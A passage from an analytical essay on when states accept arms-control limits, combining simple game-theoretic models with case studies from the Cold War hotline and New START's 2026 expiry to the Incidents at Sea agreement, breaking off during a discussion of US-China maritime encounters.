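But an agreement may not stay self-enforcing. If a new technology raises T from 3 to 6, the required chance of detection becomes 2/8, or 0.25, and the parties need monitoring they never negotiated. Perkovich argues that when the military balance shifts, the side that loses ground becomes interested in cheating or leaving. He thinks this may be how Russia came to see the INF Treaty. The interest-based claim therefore applies to keeping agreements as much as to signing them, and a government's interests when it signs may be a poor guide to its conduct ten years later.

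#### How a deal that suits both sides can fail

A self-enforcing agreement holds only if each side expects the other to keep it. Let q be a state's confidence that its rival will hold back, and L its loss if it holds back alone. Suppose also that the outcome is worth 0 if neither side holds back. With R = 4 and T = 3, restraint is the better choice when

4q − L(1 − q) ≥ 3q, which rearranges to q ≥ L/(1 + L).

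If L is 4, the state will hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that its rival will too. If both sides are only 70 per cent confident, both will arm, although each would have preferred mutual restraint and neither planned to cheat.

Misreading can have the same effect. One side might mistake a military exercise or a malfunction for a violation and retaliate, and the other might then see the retaliation as the first breach. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, cites the 1983 Able Archer crisis as an example of how a rival can mistake a regular exercise for preparations to attack. Jervis was interested in such wars, which states could have avoided without giving up any core values.

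Communication can raise q. A notice sent before an exercise, or a quick explanation after an accident, gives the other side a reason not to assume the worst. It can also reduce L, because a state that learns early of a rival's build-up has time to respond. If early warning reduces L from 4 to 1, the state needs to be only 50 per cent confident.

A promise alone adds much less. In this example, a state that intends to arm also wants its rival to hold back, so it would make the same promise as an honest state. Messages are more useful when the other side can check them, for instance against what its own radar shows an hour later.

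States may also refuse to talk for bargaining reasons. Weisiger explains that a government that seems eager for arms control may face demands for concessions elsewhere. The United States, for example, would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a treaty. The same logic can affect hotlines. The more Washington stresses the importance of its hotline with Beijing, the more resolve China can show by not answering. Both countries may benefit from the hotline overall, but either may think it gains more in a particular dispute by not answering.

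### Restraint that comes from norms

In the illustration, a state weighs gains and losses but not moral objections to a weapon. Some scholars think this misses an important source of restraint. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asked why people came to see chemical weapons as morally illegitimate when they accepted so many other new ways of killing, and looked for the answer in the history of what these weapons meant to people.

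In an interview for the American history programme BackStory, Price said that countries that used chemical weapons hid it, and that hiding it reinforced the idea that such use was abnormal. The public also never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas as it did to pictures of bombed cities. The longer armies left the weapons unused, the more people believed that nobody should use them.

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) makes a similar case about nuclear weapons. She argues that deterrence wrongly or incompletely explains why no country has used them since 1945, although she accepts that luck played some part. Her later book of the same name examines four occasions when American leaders considered using them: against Japan in 1945, and in the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars. North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation from them cannot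 explain American restraint. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, she credits the taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons.

Interests could also explain this history. Tannenwald acknowledges that realists would say the tradition of not using nuclear weapons reflects the interests of the countries that have them. Other theorists could accept that a taboo exists but explain it as a sensible convention about a weapon nobody can defend against. Deterrence may still have mattered in Vietnam, since North Vietnam had two nuclear-armed supporters, China and the Soviet Union.

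If moral restraint against using nuclear weapons did develop, it took time. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) notes that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. Non-use in the 1950s is therefore weak evidence of a taboo, although one could have grown stronger later.

Norms also matter to the testable version of the interest claim. A taboo can lower T because a government that breaks it may lose allies and public support. The agreement could then hold without inspection, but only because people had come to condemn the weapon.

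### Uncertainty and domestic politics

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman assumes that rivals can gain from restraint and asks when they commit to it in a written agreement. She argues that they are more likely to do so when political change in one country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes the other less sure what to expect. The change can have this effect even if it does not bring reformers to power, because the other country's old assessment of its rival may no longer be right.

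The effect depends on what the two sides already expect of each other. If they expect cooperation, they can hold back informally and avoid the burden of monitoring. If one of them then becomes less predictable, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light reporting. If they expect each other to cheat, they sign nothing. When they begin to doubt that expectation, cooperation can become worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman thinks such doubts probably helped produce the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's political troubles at home, while American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders were serious.

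In the illustration with L = 4, a state that is 90 per cent confident in its rival will hold back without a treaty. If its confidence falls to 50 per cent, informal restraint breaks down, but exchanging notifications may be enough to restore it. A state whose confidence rises from 10 to 50 per cent gains a reason to negotiate, but would probably want inspectors.

Signed treaties are a biased sample of the limits states accept. Downs and colleagues warn that governments avoid signing agreements they would find hard to keep. If Vaynman is right, states whose interests are very closely aligned may not sign anything either, so a list of treaties would miss the clearest cases of self-enforcing restraint. A researcher who counted only treaties could underestimate how often states hold back without inspection.

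Domestic politics can also prevent an agreement that would benefit both countries, because politicians' interests can differ from their country's. Perkovich argues that partisan division in the United States has made compromise with rivals so politically damaging that Congress would probably reject any deal Russia or China would accept. Downs and colleagues describe a similar problem in trade, where leaders keep the penalties for cheating low enough that they can still break the rules when interest groups offer them enough support in return for protection.

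### Can an agreement change what states want?

Perkovich agrees with part of Gray's paradox but thinks restraint can improve political relations as well as depend on them. Payne quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who thought that politics drove arms control much more than the reverse. The two views differ mainly over how strong each effect is, which is hard to measure because relations and agreements often improve together.

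Egel and Vaynman give more specific examples of how interests can shift. Soviet leaders had long treated secrecy around military sites as essential, partly because they feared openness would undermine the regime at home. In the mid-1980s they decided they needed less secrecy, which made intrusive inspection more acceptable. Joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests also changed both governments' views of what their instruments could do. The experiments are better evidence that cooperation itself can change a government's position, because the Soviet change on secrecy may have come from the new leadership.

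Downs and colleagues accept that states sometimes change their minds without much enforcement. They think new technology, prices, ideas and political transitions have done more for cooperation than punishment and dispute settlement combined. Their practical objection is that governments know much less about changing a rival's preferences than about penalising a violation.

Egel and Vaynman also dispute several common assumptions about arms control. They argue that rivals need not trust each other, as long as each believes the other sees a benefit in the deal. Even when rivals share an interest in an agreement, the transparency-security trade-off may prevent one. They also question whether the two sides need equal limits. To restrict a rival's weapons, the United States may have to give up something it would rather keep, such as the freedom to expand its missile defences.

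Violations also challenge the assumption that states sign only what they already planned to obey. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 missile-defence treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Soviet leaders dealt with such violations only in 1989. By then the superpowers had negotiated the INF Treaty. A violation is hard to interpret as evidence for the testable claim that states accept only limits that suit them. It suggests that the treaty prohibited something the government wanted, either when it signed or later, but also that the government was unwilling to give that thing up.

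### What would tell these explanations apart?

The explanations overlap, but each one leads to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| States accept only cheap restraint | Limits close to plans that governments had made before the talks | A government gives up a weapon it had paid for and still wanted, and keeps its word |
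| Costly limits need inspection or punishment | Deep cuts come with close monitoring or credible penalties | Deep cuts last for years with neither |
| Norms restrain states | Leaders reject a useful weapon when they have little to fear from retaliation, and give moral reasons in private | Leaders use the weapon as soon as retaliation looks unlikely |
| Political uncertainty leads to agreements | Agreements cluster after changes of leadership or unrest, with heavier monitoring between hostile states | Agreements are no more common after such changes |
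| Agreements change interests | Military plans change after cooperation begins, and officials cite what they learned from it | Plans and relations had already changed before the talks |

Most of these tests depend on timing. A government that cancels a weapon a year before it signs a ban probably gave up little by signing. But if it cancelled the weapon because of the talks, it made a real sacrifice, and the published record may look the same in both cases. Maurer points out that historians have few documents from important participants such as the Soviet Union, which makes it especially hard to tell how much those governments gave up.

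Researchers also have to decide in advance how to treat reputation. A government might give up a weapon because it fears public disgust, and both a realist and a believer in taboos could cite that case as evidence. One way to test the two explanations is to consider the weapon's military value alone. If the armed forces wanted it, could afford it and had little reason to fear retaliation, military interest does not explain why the government gave it up.

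## What does the nuclear record show?

Nuclear agreements are a good test of these explanations because the weapons mattered enormously to both superpowers and the checks ranged from none to hundreds of inspections. Five cases from 1963 to 2026 also show what governments did when their interests changed.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union could have started a nuclear war faster than they could exchange letters. American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was broadcasting his replies on Radio Moscow to save time.

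The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone so that leaders would have a written text and time to think. The link required them to give up almost no security, because they encrypted messages with a commercial Norwegian machine and neither had to show the other its own ciphers. Operators sent test messages every hour, so either side would quickly notice a fault, and neither had much reason to cheat.

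The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that this was their only purpose. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could check his message against what the planes did. Two days later Kosygin warned over the hotline of possible Soviet military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The leaders used the hotline for threats as well as reassurance. It made their intentions clearer to each other, but nobody can show that they would have gone to war without it.

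The United States and China have similar hotlines but a much poorer record of talking in a crisis. They agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998, but when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two countries added a line between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

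Differing interests probably explain much of this. The Cuban crisis frightened both Moscow and Washington, but the most likely incidents between the United States and China involve American ships and aircraft near the Chinese coast. Chinese officials have long suspected that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to operate there more boldly, so some uncertainty suits them. Institutions may also matter, since a Chinese officer who needs political approval before talking to a foreign government may be unable to answer quickly even if Beijing would benefit from the call.

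Routine contact seems easier to sustain. Perkovich notes that India and Pakistan have carried out a 1988 agreement to exchange lists of their civilian nuclear sites and not to attack them. They exchange the lists on a fixed date every year, so neither has to decide in the middle of a crisis whether answering would look weak. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Chinese president Xi Jinping called for open communication channels and ways to manage crises at a summit with the American and Russian presidents in Shenzhen in November 2026. But the three leaders' declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no commitment to answer a call.

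### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear-armed members promise not to help others get the bomb, to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

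*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) treats the NPT as a bargain that served both superpowers, though it is often described as one between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that an extra nuclear-armed ally is worth 2 to its patron and −5 to the rival superpower. If each superpower lets one ally arm, each ends up with 2 − 5 = −3. If both hold their allies back, each ends up with 0. Each could still gain 2 by cheating and arming its own ally while the other holds back, but a bomb programme takes years and large plants, so the rival would have a fair chance of noticing.

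The history partly supports this. The Soviet Union worried most about a West German bomb. It objected to an American plan for a fleet on which NATO members would share control of nuclear missiles, and the United States dropped the plan before the two governments agreed on the treaty's main articles. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both of which it protected, to stop work that could have led to weapons. An American government interested only in strengthening its side against communism might have let them continue.

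The superpowers also avoided most of the trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspectors visited other countries. Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that non-nuclear members do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. The nuclear-armed members do not have to accept the same inspections.

But collusion doesn't explain why so many other countries joined. Ireland began the push for a treaty at the United Nations in 1958, and most of Latin America agreed to a regional ban in 1967, before the NPT existed. Many governments had no use for a bomb unless a neighbour got one. Under the treaty, they gave up a weapon they didn't want to have to buy, and in return their neighbours would be inspected. They also fought for terms the superpowers did not need, including the disarmament clause and a conference every five years to review progress.

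The treaty's survival after the Cold War is the best evidence that these countries had reasons of their own. One of the two colluding superpowers disappeared in 1991, yet the members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely. South Africa secretly dismantled six weapons and then joined in 1991, when its border war had ended and its white government was preparing to give up power. American pressure influenced many of these decisions, so the evidence doesn't completely separate the two explanations. It is likely that the superpowers' interests explain the treaty's unequal terms and some of its enforcement, and that the other members' interests explain its wide membership.

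The NPT was less effective where a government badly wanted the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq built up its secret programme before the Gulf War while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. That failure led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek wider powers in 1997. Each country has to accept those powers in a separate agreement, and several have not. But because the agency already existed and could learn from its failure, governments did not have to renegotiate the NPT itself.

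### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

On the day the NPT opened for signature, Johnson announced that the superpowers would also discuss limits on their own weapons. He had been trying to arrange this since January 1967, when he wrote secretly to Kosygin. As Perkovich recounts, Johnson said that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences and more weapons that could get through Soviet defences. If he did, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to respond, and both countries would spend enormous sums without becoming much safer.

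Kosygin was not persuaded at first. The Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow, and when he met Johnson in June 1967 he argued that defensive weapons were morally better than offensive ones. By 1972 the Soviet position had changed. The United States had begun its own system, which the Senate had saved by a single vote in 1969, and Soviet leaders probably doubted that they could win a race in this technology.

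The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each side defend two sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two sides cut this to one site each in 1974. SALT I, signed the same day as the treaty, froze the number of missile launchers for five years, with the United States at about 1,700. If each American missile had carried only one warhead and all 200 permitted Soviet interceptors had worked perfectly, about 1,500 warheads would still have arrived. Each country could therefore retaliate after an attack, and neither could hope to win by striking first. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that people who want arms control to produce stability treat effective missile defences as offensive, because a well-defended country might be more willing to attack.

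Neither side gave up much that it could have built at a reasonable price. The United States finished its one permitted missile-defense site, in North Dakota, and shut it within months because Congress thought it was not worth the money. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep about 2,350 launchers, but the United States had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile, which the agreement did not restrict. The Soviet Union soon began fitting multiple warheads too, and both countries added thousands of warheads while staying within the limits.

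However, the ABM Treaty required little sacrifice from the United States only as long as the Soviet Union also held back. If the Soviet Union had extended its defences across the country, Congress might well have paid for an American equivalent, however poorly it worked. That made the treaty close to self-enforcing. Satellites could check compliance because a nationwide defence needs huge radars that take years to build, and they spotted one that the Soviet Union was building at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the treaty.

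Domestic politics made the result more expensive. The Senate demanded that any future treaty give the two countries equal numbers. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, who complained in 1972 that officials were using the SALT talks to extract "heavy additional arms expenditures" from Congress.

#### The American withdrawal

American interests changed after the Cold War. By 2001 the administration of George W. Bush was less worried about Russia than about a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, which a modest defence might stop. The administration gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. Russia was complying at the time, so better verification could not have saved the agreement.

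A changed threat only partly explains the withdrawal. Perkovich also blames a long-standing American vision of a world in which defence dominates, although physics and economics favour the attacker. He adds that many international observers concluded that the United States felt strong enough to leave agreements without severe consequences. In the short term, any such confidence was justified. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but he signed another arms treaty with Bush in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect.

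The longer-term harm is harder to judge. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), which Russia's mission in Geneva sent to the Conference on Disarmament, lists American missile defence first among the factors that damaged New START. Russia had reasons to shift the blame, and it had still signed New START eight years after the ABM Treaty ended. But Russian officials have made this complaint for more than twenty years, and in 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American defences. Some of the competition that Johnson had predicted eventually happened.

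### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. These included more than 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. He also promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, extended them in January 1992. These promises, which became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, involved no treaty, inspectors or exchange of figures.

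Both leaders had urgent reasons to act. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with tactical weapons spread across several of its republics. These weapons were small enough to steal and might have ended up under the control of new governments or nobody. Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin all wanted them back in Russia under a single command, and the weapons were there by May 1992. Negotiating the START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years, so a similar treaty on tactical weapons would have come too late.

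Bush was also giving up weapons his armed forces no longer wanted. The short-range missiles in western Germany could reach little beyond Czechoslovakia and the former East Germany, which were no longer enemy territory. The navy had to guard and store its tactical weapons, and some friendly countries did not want nuclear-armed ships in their ports.

These cuts were large and unmonitored, but they required little sacrifice. They therefore support the claim that states readily accept limits on what they no longer value, but do not show that states would accept harder limits without inspection or punishment. Trust also mattered, since Bush acted before he had any Soviet promise, although he risked little because the weapons were of no use to him whatever Gorbachev decided.

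The problems appeared when Russian interests changed. Russia's conventional forces decayed in the 1990s, and it came to rely more on tactical nuclear weapons. American officials later accused it of keeping warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate, while Russia maintained that it had kept its promise. Neither side can prove its case from public evidence, because Moscow never declared how many weapons it had at the start, and outside estimates differ by thousands.

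Perkovich explains that attempts to limit nuclear systems with ranges under 500 kilometres by treaty failed, partly because inspectors could not reliably tell whether an aircraft carried nuclear or conventional weapons. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the senior American arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, now calls Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". An exchange of figures in 1992 would not have prevented this imbalance, but it would have given both sides a common starting point for later talks.

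### New START

When the 1991 START treaty expired in December 2009, the United States and Russia lost the right to inspect each other's long-range weapons. They signed New START four months later, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The warhead limit was inexact because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

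Under the treaty, inspectors checked how many warheads were on individual missiles, which satellites cannot see. The host gave the inspectors a list covering the missiles at the base, and the inspectors then picked one missile at short notice. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to protect sensitive details, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors therefore learned the number of warheads but little about their design.

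The treaty allowed ten such inspections a year, and eight of a simpler kind. If a country had put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles and the inspectors chose at random, the chance that ten inspections would catch at least one was

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The chance of catching a cheat over three years, or 30 inspections, was about 96 per cent. A cheat could have hidden one or two overloaded missiles, but probably not enough to change the military balance. According to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

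The limits required little of Russia. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reports that the United States had 686 missiles and bombers, 14 below the limit, in the 2022 data exchange, which went ahead although Russia had just invaded Ukraine. Russia had 526, so it could have added 174 without breaking the treaty. The treaty gave Russia a cap on a larger American force, and both countries could plan with a fairly clear idea of what the other had. Winning support within the United States again required concessions. To get the Senate's consent in 2010, President Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities and warheads.

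#### Russia suspends the treaty

The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to restart them in 2022, Russia refused. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, American officials understood that Russia would keep to the numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches, but would end inspections and data exchanges. The United States called the suspension invalid. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it responded by withholding some of its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but kept to the limits.

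Putin justified the suspension of New START partly by the transparency-security trade-off, saying that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The fear was reasonable, since Ukrainian drones had struck one of these bases in December 2022, but Russia had refused inspections months before that attack. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes a more political reason from Russia's foreign ministry, which said that concessions on the treaty would be inappropriate until Washington dropped its "hostile policy". Russia was probably also using the inspections as leverage over American support for Ukraine, because they were the part of the treaty that Washington valued most.

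Both sides thus kept the self-enforcing parts of the treaty. Launch notices protect the sender, since a rival that mistakes a test for an attack might retaliate. The limits saved each side money as long as the other respected them. The inspections had survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, but they needed a political relationship that no longer existed. Without inspections, confidence in the limits declined. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the US State Department could no longer certify that Russia was complying with the treaty.

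#### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but Liang found that the US government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said it was badly negotiated and "grossly violated" and called for a better one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026). PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* reports that the United States and Russia agreed that same day to restore a high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021.

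A week later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This is the tacit restraint that Schelling and Halperin described, but it is easier to sustain for launchers than for warheads. Satellites can count silos and submarines, so a large increase in launchers would be visible. Either side could add warheads to existing missiles with much less risk of detection. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if restraint broke down.

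The United States wants the next agreement to include China, which refuses to join at this stage. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. An equal limit near China's present level would require the United States and Russia to cut by almost 90 per cent, while one near their levels would let China expand eightfold.

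Perkovich identifies a further difficulty. American officials think they have to deter Russia and China at the same time, so they want stronger forces than either rival has. Suppose, to simplify, that the United States insists on as many weapons as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on at least as many as the United States. With U, R and C for the three arsenals, this means

U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U, so C ≤ 0

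No agreement could meet both demands unless China gave up all its weapons. This overstates the conflict, because deterrence does not require matching a rival warhead for warhead. But the calculation shows why three countries that would all save money through restraint might still find no warhead limits they could all accept, even with perfect inspection.

When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they set no numerical limits. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The promise on proliferation fits the idea of collusion, because all three governments gain if other countries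 don't acquire nuclear weapons, even while they compete with one another.

In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the declaration useful but far from sufficient. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022. The five have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without concrete results on arms control. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. China would then have to accept its present inferiority before the United States or Russia had promised any cuts.

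Even the promised dialogue may be difficult. In June, Российская газета's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had tied talks on strategic stability to a change in American policy towards Russia. The day after the summit, in Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, he called the declaration a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon. He added that nuclear risks could not be separated from the other factors that affect strategic stability, including new military technology. Kennedy and Khrushchev kept the 1963 hotline separate from such questions and agreed on it while still divided over Berlin, Cuba and the size of their arsenals.

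## What does the record on conventional weapons show?

Governments value nuclear weapons so highly that nuclear agreements may be a poor guide to limits on other weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to limit many kinds of weapons, from poisoned arrows in ancient Hindu law to cluster bombs in 2008, and asked why some worked and others failed.

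### Scharre and Lamberth's comparison

Their summary lists 44 attempts, giving the weapon, the date, the type of limit, whether the limit was legally binding, why states wanted it and whether it succeeded. An attempt counts as a success if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if a few states broke the rules. By this standard, about 26 attempts succeeded wholly or mostly, and six failed outright. The other twelve were short-lived, had mixed results, collapsed after the Cold War or left too little evidence to judge.

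Scharre and Lamberth explain the results with two sets of criteria. The first, desirability, is how much states want a limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, such as needless suffering, harm to civilians or the risk of setting off a war. Military value usually counts for more. Most governments have given up poison gas, while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible than gas but also much more useful.

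The second set concerns feasibility, meaning whether states could make a limit work if they wanted one. A limit is more feasible if it draws a clear line, armed forces can obey it in practice, states can see whether others are complying, and only a few states have to agree. "No gas" is a clear line. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both bombed military targets but avoided cities, a limit that was much easier to break by accident. In August 1940 German crews hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

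The coding gives some support to the emphasis on clear lines. Three of the 44 attempts let states keep using a weapon but restricted how they used it. The rules on submarines and the 1980 rules on land mines failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Legal status seems to matter less. Six attempts rested on informal agreements or tacit restraint, and none failed outright. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law does. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing German soldiers caught with it.

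The overall success rate is probably too high. Scharre and Lamberth code the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful despite the enormous Soviet programme that violated it. Chemical weapons alone account for several of the entries. The list omits most talks that never produced an agreement, including the 1932 conference that tried to limit the size of armies. The summary also doesn't score each attempt on military value, clarity or ease of verification, so readers can't check how well these criteria predict success. The criteria are more useful as a checklist than as a tested theory.

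Most of the criteria concern what a state gains or loses, so they come close to the claim that states accept only limits that suit them. Perceived horror is the exception because it leaves room for norms. The five cases below test the claim about self-interest on very different kinds of limit. Four are among the 44, and the fifth, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, restricts conduct rather than weapons.

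| Agreement | What it restricts | How others would notice a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships and aircraft | The other crew sees it | Far fewer incidents; it outlived the Soviet Union |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Soldiers with the same eye injury | Wide observance, as far as outsiders can tell |
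| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Sinking merchant ships without warning | Survivors and missing ships | All sides abandoned them in the Second World War |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Making, keeping and using these mines | Mines in the ground | Over 160 members, but five left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Conventional forces in Europe, 1990 | Numbers of tanks, guns and aircraft | Inspections and data exchanges | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |

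### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often bumped each other, aimed weapons at each other and shone searchlights at each other's bridges, while aircraft flew low over ships. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had proposed talks two months before the crash, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the quick agreement to naval staffs, who settled the text in two nine-day sessions away from political attention. The American navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

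Pedrozo (2012) sets out the U.S.-Soviet rules in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships must keep well clear of each other, and a ship shadowing another may not get in its way. Ships and aircraft may not simulate attacks, and aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships. Captains use agreed codes to signal what they are doing, and each side gives public warning of dangerous activities on the high seas. The Soviet delegation also wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused. Both navies could therefore keep watching each other closely, and neither gave up much except mock attacks and games of chicken.

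According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the figures from another writer, and American-Soviet relations were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not be the only cause of the fall. It faced a harder test during the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. There were no serious incidents between them.

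The two navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how these reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that the Soviet Union might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish social events, although their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

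In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well". He said a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after he raised it at a yearly meeting, and that the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. Secrecy helped, because an admiral would find it much harder to admit fault in public. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the rules and promise to punish him.

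This case fits the interest-based claim best. The rules protected the ships of whichever side obeyed them, and a navy that broke them could expect the same treatment at the next encounter, so the agreement was close to self-enforcing. It needed no inspectors because the crew of the affected ship saw every breach. The yearly review helped the two sides agree on what they had seen and what to change. Other countries adopted the idea, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* counts twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed agreements of this kind with Moscow.

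The rules could not settle a dispute over who had a right to be in a place. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters where the Soviet Union said foreign warships needed its permission. The governments resolved the dispute in 1989 by agreeing on the law, and the Soviet Union accepted that warships may pass peacefully through another country's coastal waters without asking permission.

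### Why the arrangement with China did less

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for yearly talks like those between the American and Soviet navies. American negotiators kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War. The agreement also left out the special signals between ships.

Dangerous encounters continued. In March 2001 a Chinese frigate ordered an American survey ship to leave the Yellow Sea, and the collision near Hainan followed a week later. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency stop.

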